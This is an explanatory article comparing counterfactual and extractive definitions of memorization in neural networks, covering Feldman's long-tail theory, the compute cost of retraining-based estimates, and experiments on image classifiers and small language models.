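# Counterfactual and extractive definitions of memorization in neural networks, and what each costs to measure

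## Two questions about what a trained model has memorized

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training sets those values by fitting the function to examples. A well-trained network learns patterns that hold beyond its training data, but it usually also retains details of individual examples, such as the label of one odd photograph or a phone number from a single web page. Memorization is the retention of such details, and researchers test for it in two main ways.

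Counterfactual memorization is the expected gain in a model's performance on an example from including that example in its training set. Measuring it means training many models, some with the example and some without, and comparing their performance on it. Extractive definitions count an example as memorized if someone can get the trained model to generate it. Testing this means prompting one trained model and checking whether it generates the example. The two tests give opposite results for some kinds of text.

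### Training runs and their randomness

The training set is the collection of examples, such as labelled photographs or web pages. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure. The training algorithm draws a small random batch of examples, often between 32 and 1,024, and computes a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and draws the next batch. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. Training often takes several epochs, so a network can process the same example many times.

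A training run is this whole process, from the starting parameters to the finished model. At least two parts of it are random, the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data, so two runs on the same training set produce different models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the spread in final loss for a language model with 300 million parameters, over five runs per condition. Changing only the starting values gave a standard deviation of 0.0076, changing only the data order gave 0.0072, and changing both gave 0.0082, so either source alone produces nearly as much variation as both together.

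Those differences in average loss are small, but they can hide large differences on single items. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs at each of five model sizes. Apart from two outlier runs, accuracy was similar across runs of the same size. But the runs agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice questions, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

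Memorization also varies between training runs. *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks* (2022) reports an experiment that trained a small image classifier for each of a hundred test images, then repeated the training five times with new random seeds. The same image could score as memorized after one run and not after another.

### How a language model produces text

A classifier takes an input and gives a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as "cat" or "lorry". A generative model produces new items of the kind it trained on, such as text or images. Extraction in the sense used here needs a generative model, because a classifier outputs only label probabilities. The counterfactual test works for both, as long as there is a way to score performance on a single example.

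Language models generate text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or sometimes single characters. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In an example from *The Secret Sharer*, "lamb" should get a high probability after "Mary had a little", and "the" a low one. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text, and training increases it for the texts in the training set. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that the optimal solution to this task, taken literally, would be to memorize which token follows every passage in the training data.

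Software generates text by feeding the model a prompt, picking a next token, appending it to the prompt and repeating. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a given prompt always produces the same output. Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the output can vary.

The choice between greedy decoding and sampling matters a good deal for extraction. Experimenters typically split a training text into a prefix, which serves as the prompt, and a suffix, which the model should produce. Suppose the suffix has 50 tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding reproduces the suffix every time, while sampling reproduces it with probability 0.9 to the power of 50, or about once in 200 attempts. The probability that sampling from a given prompt produces the suffix exactly is called the suffix's generation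 probability.

### The two definitions in words

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined counterfactual memorization for classifiers. Informally, a learning algorithm memorizes an example's label if a model trained on the full training set predicts that label but a model trained without the example probably would not. The amount of label memorization is the difference between the two probabilities of predicting the label correctly. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, extended the definition to text by allowing any measure of performance. They used the share of tokens a model predicts correctly given the true preceding tokens. A text's score is the average for models trained with it (IN models) minus the average for models trained without it (OUT models).

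*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) presents a thought experiment in which an English speaker and a German speaker both memorize a German paragraph and recite it perfectly. The German speaker could have guessed many of the words from grammar and meaning, so their recital depends less on memory. Counterfactual memorization accounts for this by subtracting what a model could have predicted anyway, while extraction in its basic form records only whether the model reproduces the text.

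*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* gives the basic definition of extraction: a string is extractable if the model produces it as the most likely continuation of some prompt. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) restricted the prompt to the words that precede the string in the training data. If the data contain "My phone number is 555-6789", and greedy decoding from the first four words yields the number, the number counts as extractable. This kind of test is called discoverable extraction.

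Besides the subtraction, the definitions differ in what they describe. Counterfactual memorization describes a training procedure applied to a dataset. Feldman's definition takes the algorithm, the dataset and the example as inputs, not a particular model. The score is an average over training runs, so any one model may not match it.

An extraction result is a property of one finished model under one way of prompting it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) lists what an experimenter has to fix before a result is meaningful: the model, the decoding method, the rule for choosing prompts, the way of scoring, and the rule that turns a score into a verdict. Changing any of these can change the result. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, the same 6-billion-parameter model reproduced 33% of the test sequences from 50-token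 prompts and 65% from 450-token prompts. A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that the model has not memorized a text. *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of memorization in large language models, likewise notes that extraction underestimates what the parameters hold because it finds only what known methods can reach.

Retraining a model on the same data can also change which texts it completes word for word. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters five times on the same data. They had removed exact copies of 151,598 texts from that data, though near-duplicates (texts that differ only slightly) often remained. They then prompted all five models with the openings of these texts. The number completed word for word varied little, from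 60,000 to 66,100 per model, but only 34,185 texts were completed by all five, so much of the difference in which texts each model completed was due to chance.

### Four texts under both tests

A made-up example shows where the tests give different results. A training set of web pages contains a random 20-digit code in one document, thousands of copies of a software licence, a page that counts upwards from 1, and a page of garbled characters. A research team trains 200 models, each on a random half of the pages, so every page has about 100 IN models and 100 OUT models. The team scores each model by the share of suffix tokens it predicts correctly, treating each digit of the code as one token. It also trains one model on all the pages and prompts it with each text's prefix, using greedy decoding.

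| Text | IN accuracy | OUT accuracy | Counterfactual score | Does the single model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random code, in one document | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.81 | Probably |
| Licence, thousands of copies | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Counting sequence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Garbled text | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 | No |

An OUT model can only guess the code, so it gets one digit in ten right. Suppose that nine in ten IN models learn the whole code and the tenth only guesses. The IN average is then 0.91 and the score is 0.81. Extraction should also succeed, because a model whose top guess is right at every step reproduces the code under greedy decoding. Chance doesn't explain such a success, since random guessing gets all 20 digits right only once in 10 to the power of 20 attempts. But if the single model tested for extraction is one that only guesses, extraction fails while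 the counterfactual score stays at 0.81.

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues added one sentence containing a social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small character-level model on the result. When given the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the model produced the rest of the number under greedy decoding.

A string that appears in only one document can still come up many times in training. GPT-2, the OpenAI language model from which Carlini and colleagues extracted random identifiers found in single documents, went through its training data about 12 times, and a document can repeat a string. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested single exposure by inserting new texts into one training batch. With a batch of 128 examples, their 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced at most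 about 12 tokens of an ordinary text, and about 5 when they had shuffled its tokens. They conclude that word-for-word memorization after one exposure in pre-training is probably an illusion in models up to that size. So the code in the toy example has to be one that came up repeatedly in training.

GPT-2 reproduces the entire MIT software licence, which occurs thousands of times in its training data. Leaving out one copy changes nothing, because the OUT models, which are trained without that copy, still see many others. The resulting score of zero correctly measures what that copy contributed, but it would be badly wrong to conclude from it that the model hasn't memorized the licence.

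The counting sequence also scores zero, even if no copy of the page remains, because other numbers in the training data are enough to teach the rule. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) call this reconstruction in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* and note that a model can reproduce such a sequence perfectly even if it never appeared in training. A basic extraction test still counts it as memorized, which Ghosh and colleagues regard as mistaking learning for memorization. Cooper and colleagues propose a version of the test that requires the model to give the text a higher generation probability than it gives to matched non-training text, meaning text of the same kind that the model cannot have trained on. A counting sequence would fail this test, but the licence should pass, since a comparable licence written after training would be much harder to predict word for word.

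Garbled text fails both tests because even the IN models did not learn it. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern among the hardest documents in their data, many of which were badly formatted or in foreign languages. A counterfactual score near zero can therefore mean either that every model predicts the text or that none does. The IN and OUT averages distinguish these cases, so both are worth keeping.

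Prashanth and colleagues sorted the texts reproduced by the Pythia models, a family of open language models, into three groups: texts with at least six duplicates in the training data, repeating or incrementing patterns, and everything else. The third group, which is the most like the random code, made up 11% of the texts reproduced by the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters. Prashanth and colleagues did not compute counterfactual scores, but if the toy example is any guide, most of what an extraction test finds in such a model would score low on a counterfactual test.

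### Where the definitions came from

Feldman was trying to explain why a good learning method for classifiers would memorize labels that look useless. Deep networks typically fit 95 to 100% of their training labels even when they get only 50 to 80% right on new data. They can also fit more than 90% of randomly assigned labels in ImageNet, a large image collection.

His answer starts with the observation that real data contain many rare subtypes, often with a single example each. From one example, an algorithm can't tell a one-off outlier from the first example of a subtype that will appear again. It has to memorize both to label later examples of the subtype correctly. To prove this, he needed to distinguish labels that a model memorizes from labels it could infer from the rest of the data, which can be done by comparing models trained with and without the example. Later researchers used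 similar comparisons to find mislabelled data and to study translation systems that produce text unrelated to their input.

Extraction came out of computer security. *The Secret Sharer* warned that an auto-complete system trained on private messages might finish one user's sentence with another user's secret. The GPT-2 study then showed that an outsider with only query access could recover training text from a large public model. Of 1,800 candidate outputs, 604 contained memorized training text, and some gave the contact details of private individuals. Later research examined copyright, for instance *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). Cooper and colleagues report that litigants now frequently cite scientific papers on extraction.

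Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, place the counterfactual definitions under research on generalization and the extraction definitions under security and privacy. But the categories overlap. Privacy was also one of Feldman's motives, and Ghosh and colleagues class counterfactual memorization as a privacy measure, because a gap between IN and OUT performance lets an attacker work out whether an example was in the training set.

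Computing requirements have probably influenced researchers' choice of test as much as purpose has. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues set the counterfactual definition aside because it requires training hundreds or thousands of models, which is impractical for large models. Raunak and Menezes (2022) give the same reason for developing their own extraction test in *Finding Memo*, a study of machine translation.

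## Image classifiers retrained without some of their images

Image classifiers are small enough that researchers can train thousands of them. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) trained 10,000 classifiers for their main experiment to test the long-tail theory, Feldman's explanation of why networks memorize labels. They used these classifiers to estimate a label-memorization score for every training image in MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet (about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes).

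### The long-tail theory

Feldman argued that an algorithm has to memorize rare examples because it can't tell the useful ones from one-off outliers. He models each class as a mixture of subpopulations, with a few common ones and a long tail of rare ones. Photographs of birds, for instance, cover many species, shown in close-up, in foliage or against the sky. A singleton is the only image from its subpopulation in a dataset of n images. Its label is worth remembering if the subpopulation makes up about one in n of all images, but nearly useless if the subpopulation is much rarer.

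Feldman put a price on ignoring singletons. In his model the algorithm doesn't know which subpopulations are the common ones, and it often can't predict the label of a subpopulation it has never seen. The expected error of any algorithm on new data is then at least

optimal error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons that the trained model mislabels)

with

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹],

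where α is the frequency of a subpopulation and E is the average over the possible frequencies. The chance that a subpopulation of frequency α appears exactly once among n examples is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. So τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once, which is also the error the model adds by getting it wrong.

Feldman's numerical example uses the Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons and τ₁ is about 0.47/n, roughly five times the frequency of the rarest subpopulation. If there are ten equally common classes, an algorithm that can only guess the labels of singletons has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum of about 15%.

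The argument also applies to wrong labels. If a singleton's label is more likely to be right than any other label, the best policy is to learn it, so an algorithm tuned for accuracy will memorize some wrong labels too.

The theory's conclusion depends on the shape of the tail. If no subpopulation has a frequency near 1/n, nearly all the singletons are so rare that ignoring them has almost no effect on accuracy. Nobody knows the true frequencies for a collection of photographs, so Feldman and Zhang tested two consequences of the theory. Memorized images should noticeably improve test accuracy, and many of them should do so by helping the model classify one or a few similar test images.

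### The formula and the cost of applying it directly

Let S be the training set, xᵢ the i-th image, yᵢ its label, A the training algorithm and h a model that the algorithm produces. The amount of label memorization is

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, training on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, training on S without example i].

Both probabilities are over the randomness of training.

Feldman proved that the average memorization score equals, in expectation, the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. One ordinary training run therefore gives a fair estimate of how much a classifier memorizes on average, but identifying which images it memorizes takes much more computation.

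In each training run, the model either predicts an image's label correctly or doesn't. The share of correct results over k runs has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√k), so reaching a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² runs. Models trained on the full dataset can be reused for every image, but each image also needs its own set of models trained without it. Scoring n images one at a time therefore takes on the order of n/σ² runs. For σ = 0.1, 25 runs per image are enough, which comes to 1.25 million runs for 50,000 images. One CIFAR-100 run took Feldman and Zhang about four hours on a single graphics processor, so scoring every image this way would have taken about 5 million processor-hours, which isn't feasible.

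### Scoring every image with the same models

The way around this is to leave out many images at once. A model trained on a random 70% of the dataset is an IN model for those images and an OUT model for the other 30%, so every run contributes to every image's score. The procedure takes a training set, a test set, a training algorithm, a subset size m and a number of runs t:

1. Draw t random subsets of the training set, each with m images.
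2. Train one model on each subset.
3. For each training image, compute the share of its IN models that label it correctly and subtract the share of its OUT models that do. This is its memorization score.
4. For each pair of a training image and a test image, compute the share of the training image's IN models that label the test image correctly and subtract the share of its OUT models that do. This is the influence of the training image on the test image.
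5. Return all the scores.

Only step 2 involves training; the other steps just count results. With 2,000 runs and an inclusion rate of 70%, an image has about 1,400 IN models and 600 OUT models. If all the IN models and 150 of the OUT models label it correctly, its memorization score is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Memorization is the special case of influence in which the training image and the test image are the same, so some papers call it self-influence.

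In the *Supplemental Material for “What Neural Networks Memorize and Why”*, Feldman and his co-author prove that the expected squared error of each score is at most

1/(pt) + 1/((1 − p)t) + e^(−pt/16)/2,

where p is the smaller of m/n and 1 − m/n. The exponential term covers the unlikely case in which an image ends up with too few models on one side. The number of images appears only through the ratio m/n, so at a fixed inclusion rate about 1/σ² runs are enough for a dataset of any size.

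For 2,000 runs at a 70% inclusion rate, p is 0.3 and the bound is 1/600 + 1/1,400 plus a negligible amount, or about 0.0024. The standard deviation is at most the square root of this bound, about 0.05. With 4,000 runs, the limit falls to about 0.035.

The real error is smaller than the proof's bound. The proof uses half the runs to estimate the IN share and the other half, with one image fewer per subset, to estimate the OUT share, whereas the experiment used every model for both. The proof also uses a loose bound on the variance. For the difference between two proportions measured on 1,400 and 600 models, the variance can't exceed (1/1,400 + 1/600)/4, so the standard deviation is at most about 0.024.

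### What changes when models train on 70% of the data

The procedure estimates an image's average score in a random 70% of the dataset, which can differ from its score in the full dataset because models trained on less data generalize less well. On CIFAR-100, the models trained on 70% of the images labelled 72.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 75.9% for a model trained on all of them. If both kinds of model fit their training images almost perfectly, the average score at 70% is about 0.04 higher than with direct leave-one-out.

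The difference can be much larger for an image with a near-duplicate. Suppose a rare photograph has one near-duplicate in the training set, and models label it correctly only if they trained on at least one of the two. Direct leave-one-out gives a score of 0, because the other copy is always present. If each model instead trains on a random 70% of the images, about 30% of the models trained without the photograph also lack its near-duplicate. The other 70% still label the photograph correctly, as do all the models trained with it, so the score is about 0.3. Feldman and Zhang describe their estimates as essentially as accurate as true leave-one-out influences, which is probably fair for an image with no near-duplicates but not for one like this.

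A higher inclusion rate would bring the estimate closer to the original formula but leave fewer OUT models for each image. At 99%, 2,000 runs would produce only about 20 per image. Feldman and Zhang chose 70% as a rough compromise. They also note that at 50% the influence is closely related to the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages a member's contribution over all possible groups.

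Whatever the inclusion rate, an image's exposure depends on the rest of the dataset. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) showed this in *The Privacy Onion Effect* using membership inference, an attack that predicts whether an image was in a model's training set by comparing the model's output with those of IN and OUT models. They trained 200,000 classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, and each took 16 processor-seconds to train. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the attack identified 1.5% of the training images, but only 0.1% of those outside the 5,000 most exposed. After Carlini and colleagues deleted those 5,000 images and retrained, the attack identified 0.6% of the remaining images.

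Images that had been safe became outliers once their more extreme neighbours were removed. The effect was fairly local. For ten images whose exposure rose most, deleting 25 well-chosen neighbours produced 56% of the increase from deleting all 5,000. This experiment measured exposure to an attack, not label memorization, but both measures compare IN models with OUT models, so a memorization score should depend on an image's neighbours in a similar way.

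### Which images the classifiers memorized, and whether it helped

Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 models on ImageNet and 4,000 each on CIFAR-100 and MNIST. They used ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image network, for ImageNet and CIFAR-100, and a smaller network for MNIST. Images with memorization scores near 0 were clearly typical of their class, while those with scores near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled.

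About 32% of ImageNet's training images, or roughly 410,000, had memorization scores of 0.3 or more. Removing them all and retraining lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. The memorized images therefore contributed modestly more to accuracy than the random ones, even though they include the mislabelled images, which one would expect to be useless or harmful. Feldman and Zhang suggest that most random images are easy ones that add nothing to what the model learns from the others.

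To test a more specific prediction of the theory, Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and training on it raised accuracy on the test image by at least 0.15.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Different test images in them | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
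| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Most of the affected test images depend on a single training image, as the theory predicts for subpopulations with one representative. MNIST has few pairs, which also fits the theory, because handwritten digits vary little and each class has many examples. The list of pairs varies somewhat between experiments. Two separate sets of 2,000 runs on CIFAR-100 produced 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of the pairs in each list also appeared in the other.

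A retraining experiment gives more direct evidence for the pairs. Feldman and Zhang trained 100 models on all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images and another 100 without the training images that appeared in the pairs, which numbered at most 1,015. Removing these images lowered average test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. Memorizing the removed images therefore improved accuracy almost entirely on the test images paired with them.

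Some of that benefit comes from how the dataset was assembled. The pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, and CIFAR-100 has many such images split between its training and test sets. Memorizing one copy helps a model classify the other correctly, an advantage it wouldn't have with new photographs. More than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, though, and most of those pairs showed similar but separate scenes. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) counts the experiment as validation of the theory for images and cites corroborating work on text. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples also helps a model with new combinations of rare features.

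The most direct challenge comes from Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They gave every training image an extra random label and added an output layer to the network to predict it. Only the added layer learned from the random labels, so it could succeed only if the network's internal description of an image was specific enough to single it out. On ImageNet, with 100,000 possible random labels, the layer predicted the correct one for about 70% of images. On CIFAR-100, an image's result on this test had almost no correlation with its memorization score (0.08, where 1 is perfect).

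Becker and colleagues conclude that Feldman and Zhang's score really measures generalization, meaning whether a model can label an image after training on the rest of the dataset. They add that two images that resemble each other but nothing else in the dataset won't score high even if the model has memorized both. Their description is largely correct, because when a network fits all its training labels, the IN share is 1 for every image and scores differ only because of the OUT models. But it is a weak objection to using the score for the long-tail theory, which is about labels that a model can't infer from other images. The random-label test measures whether the network has kept enough detail to recognize an image, and it works for typical images as well as strange ones.

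Becker and colleagues used the same method to suppress memorization, penalizing the network whenever the extra layer succeeded. With a vision transformer, another type of image network, this raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, with a different network, even a small penalty lowered accuracy, and results on a version of the dataset without the duplicates suggested that the duplicates were part of the reason. In a version of ImageNet with deliberately rare classes, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, while the effect on larger classes was mixed. That experiment used ten times the penalty that worked best on ordinary ImageNet, so it may overstate the harm. Still, the pattern agrees with Feldman's theory that memorization helps when data are scarce relative to their variety.

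### A shortcut that failed

Feldman and Zhang also tried to avoid most of the retraining. A ResNet50 turns an image into a list of numbers, called its representation, and a final layer turns those numbers into class probabilities. The final layer alone has more than 200,000 parameters for CIFAR-100, so it seemed possible that most of the memorization happened there. They trained one network on all 50,000 images, saved each image's representation, and then trained only a new final layer on each of 4,000 random subsets. Each run took 20 seconds instead of four hours.

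The shortcut found 38 images with memorization scores above 0.25. Full retraining had found 18,099.

The saved representations came from a network that had trained on every image. The new final layers were trained without the left-out images, but the layers below had already learned to place each one close to other images of its class, so the OUT models still carried information from the images they were meant to exclude. Their test accuracy also points to this, since the new final layers reached 75.8%, almost exactly the accuracy of the network trained on all the data, while models trained from scratch on 70% of it reached only 72.3%. The shortcut also harmed the influence estimates, as most of the 457 high-influence pairs it found showed no visual similarity.

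Feldman and Zhang take this as evidence that most memorization happens in the layers before the last. The result also means that an experimenter who wants a true counterfactual has to keep the example out of all training, including any earlier stage that produced the features.

### Larger classifiers

In *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) tested whether larger networks, which can fit more arbitrary labels, also memorize more. They repeated the subset procedure for networks of different sizes, with 400 runs per network at a 70% inclusion rate. On CIFAR-100, the average memorization score rose up to a depth of 20 layers and then fell slightly, while on ImageNet it kept rising with network size.

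The two parts of the score explain both results. As a network grows, the IN share and the OUT share both rise. At first the IN share rises faster, so the score goes up. Once the IN share reaches 100%, only the OUT share can keep rising, so the average score falls. For instance, when Lukasik and colleagues trained on all of CIFAR-100, networks with 44 and 110 layers both fitted every training label, but test accuracy rose from 71% with 44 layers to 73% with 110. None of their ImageNet networks had reached an IN share of 100%.

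In larger networks, more images scored close to 0 and more also scored close to 1, which the averages do not show. Two proxies that take less compute and correlate well with the score also failed to show this pattern. The images whose scores rose with network size were often mislabelled or ambiguous. One was labelled "willow tree", but the largest network predicted "forest", which is arguably just as good an answer. As networks improve, OUT models become more likely to predict the sensible label for such images instead of the dataset's, while IN models still fit the dataset's label.

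The share of images that follow each pattern is less certain. According to the paper's abstract, larger models memorize most examples less. But when Lukasik and colleagues treated changes smaller than 0.10 as no change, scores stayed constant for about 40% of CIFAR-100 images, rose for 30%, rose and then fell for 19%, and fell for 11%. With a cut-off of 0.05, the last two groups grew to 32% and 15%, together still less than half of the images. With only 400 runs, the standard deviation of a single score can reach about 0.055, so some of the smaller changes may be noise.

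Lukasik and colleagues also studied distillation, in which a small "student" network learns from the predictions of a large "teacher" instead of directly from the labels. Distillation from a 110-layer teacher lowered a 32-layer student's training accuracy from 98% to 95% and raised its test accuracy from 69% to 73%. Of the images that the student memorized less, 97% were of the kind whose scores rise with network size. Most of these probably had bad or ambiguous labels, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the theory that memorization helps accuracy. In Feldman's account, an algorithm memorizes such labels only because it can't distinguish them from useful rare examples, and a teacher's predictions may provide some of the information needed to do so.

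*Captured by Captions* (2025) measured memorization in CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions instead of assigning labels. It used a different memorization score and found a slightly higher average in a larger model (0.457 against 0.438). Here too, badly annotated images scored higher, with an average of 0.586 for images with wrong captions.

### Why an extraction test says little about labels

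The label is the only part of a training example that a classifier can output. Counting how many labels it reproduces when shown its training images would just measure its training accuracy.

Lukasik and colleagues' 110-layer network reproduces essentially every training label in CIFAR-100, so this test would count all 50,000 as memorized. But the network also correctly labels 73% of the test images, which it has never seen. It could presumably have predicted a similar share of the training labels without training on the corresponding images, and its output doesn't show which ones.

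A CIFAR-100 label has only 100 possible values, and a good classifier usually picks the right one for an unfamiliar image. Measuring whether a classifier memorized a label therefore depends mainly on how often classifiers trained without that image still predict the label correctly. This baseline often matters less for a long and unusual passage of text, because a model is very unlikely to produce the passage without having trained on it.

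Randomly assigned labels are the exception, because a model that has not trained on such a label can predict it no better than chance. The baseline is therefore known in advance, and one model is enough. This let Becker and colleagues measure memorization without training any OUT models, but only for labels they had made up.

Researchers can sometimes recover the training images themselves, using a classifier's parameters rather than its outputs. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues did this for small two-class networks trained on about 500 images in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022).

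## Small language models trained with and without a document

An image classifier makes one prediction per image, which is either right or wrong, but a language model predicts every token in a document, so a counterfactual test for text has to combine hundreds of predictions into one number. Zhang and colleagues, who released their study in 2021 and published the final version in 2023, used the share of tokens that a model predicts correctly. They trained 1,200 small language models to find out which documents a model predicts well only after training on them.

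Zhang and colleagues started from the observation that extraction mostly finds text with many copies in the training data. Psychologists distinguish semantic memory, which holds general knowledge, from episodic memory, which holds particular events. The researchers assume that knowledge found in many documents is like semantic memory and that details found in only one are like episodic memory. On this assumption, leaving a document out of training should remove only the details that no other document supplies.

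### The formula and the measure of performance

The score of a training document x is

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x), where S contains x] − E[M(A(S′), x), where S′ does not contain x].

Here A is the training algorithm, S and S′ are random subsets of the full dataset, and M(f, x) is the performance of model f on x. E is the average over the choice of subsets and the randomness of training. One collection of models trained on random subsets is enough to score every document, as with the image classifiers.

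When M is per-token accuracy, a token counts as correct if the model ranks it first given the true text before it, so an error at one token doesn't affect the next. Extraction is stricter because the model has to continue from its own output. At 90% accuracy, a model makes about five errors in a 50-token passage, and any one of them prevents a word-for-word match. A document can therefore have a high counterfactual score even if no model reproduces it.

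Accuracy also limits how high a score can go. If the OUT models already predict 80% of a document's tokens, the score can't exceed 0.20, even if the IN models predict every token. Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce this effect by applying the logit function, log(a/(1 − a)), to each accuracy a before averaging. On the logit scale, a rise from 98% to 99% counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 67%. The two versions ranked documents similarly, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.95, so the researchers kept plain accuracy because it is easier to interpret.

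In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) instead used the logarithm of a suffix's generation probability. Differences between logarithms reflect ratios of probabilities, so a rise from one in a billion to one in a million counts as much as a rise from one in a thousand to certainty. This measure can detect memorization long before extraction becomes practical.

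The experimenter also has to decide what to leave out of the training data. Tiwari and colleagues tested 50 passages from Wikipedia text and retrained a model with 124 million parameters for each one, removing only the specific pairing of prefix and suffix. For the prefix "I live in the" and the suffix "United States of America", for example, the country's name stayed in the data wherever it followed other words, so the score measures memory of the pairing, not of the name.

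### 400 models for each text collection

Zhang and colleagues used three collections: RealNews (news articles), C4 (general web pages) and the English part of Wiki-40B (Wikipedia articles). They took the first 2²¹ documents (about 2.1 million) of each and trained 400 models per collection. Each model had about 112 million parameters and was trained on a random 25% of the documents (roughly 524,000). For each document, about 100 models were therefore trained with it (the IN models) and about 300 without it (the OUT models).

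The inclusion rate is much lower than the 70% that Feldman and Zhang used for images. A low rate saves computation and provides plenty of OUT models, but it also makes the scores differ more from those for the full collection, probably by raising them.

Each model trained for 60 epochs, far more than is usual for language models. Zhang and colleagues chose this deliberately so that the models would overfit, meaning that they would keep improving on their training data while getting worse on new text. Overfitting began at around epoch 5. The final accuracies show how large the gap became:

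| Per-token accuracy | RealNews | C4 | Wiki-40B (English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training documents | 47.59% | 44.21% | 66.35% |
| Validation documents, not used in training | 31.09% | 27.90% | 49.55% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 16.50 | 16.31 | 16.80 |

A left-out document is like a validation document to an OUT model, so the average memorization score should be close to the gap, or about 0.16 to 0.17 in all three collections. Feldman proved this relation for labels, and it gives a baseline for reading individual scores. For example, a news report with a score of 0.15 (15 percentage points) is about average for this experiment.

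The table also shows that these models were far from reproducing their training data verbatim. Even after 60 passes, they correctly predicted fewer than half of the tokens in the news articles and web pages.

### How many models a stable ranking needs

Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models instead of comparing two whose training data differed by a single document, because the randomness of training would obscure the effect of one document. To find out how many models are enough, they divided the 400 into separate groups of equal size, ranked the documents using each group's models and compared the rankings.

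Rankings differed considerably between small groups of models. A group of six averages only 1.5 IN models per document, and about 18% of documents would have none. The rank correlation between groups was starting to level off near 1 at 96 models, and by 192 it had little room to rise. Rankings from 192 models also had a correlation of at least 0.992 with those from all 400, although this figure is somewhat inflated because the 400 include the 192.

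Feldman and Zhang used 2,000 to 4,000 models per image collection. Text needs fewer, probably because each language model contributes an average over many tokens, which varies less from run to run than an image classifier's single right or wrong answer. If accuracy on a document has a standard deviation of 0.03 between models of the same kind, the standard error of the document's score is about 0.007 with 96 models and 0.0035 with 400. Either is small enough to tell a score of 0.15 from one of 0.20, but not to order two documents whose scores differ by 0.002.

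### Which documents scored high and low

The highest scores went to unconventional text, such as passages in capital letters, tables, lists and pages in several languages. Most documents with intermediate scores were ordinary reports of specific events. Low scores were typical of pages produced from a template. These examples come from the study:

| Score | Collection | Document |
|---|---|---|
| 0.756 | C4 | Page about a pirated game, with long rows of repeated characters |
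| 0.655 | RealNews | News report from 1937, entirely in capitals |
| 0.632 | RealNews | Greyhound racing tips and results |
| 0.581 | RealNews | Article in Arabic with passages in English |
| 0.512 | Wiki-40B | List of a scientist's books in Russian and Azerbaijani |
| 0.495 | Wiki-40B | Short Python program from an article about software |
| 0.284 | RealNews | Report on a Texas school that withdrew a student's suspension |
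| 0.283 | Wiki-40B | Article on the 2003 crash of a Polish military helicopter |
| 0.154 | RealNews | Report on the arrest of a Bahraini human rights activist |
| 0.036 | RealNews | Notice of new stock options, one of many with the same wording |
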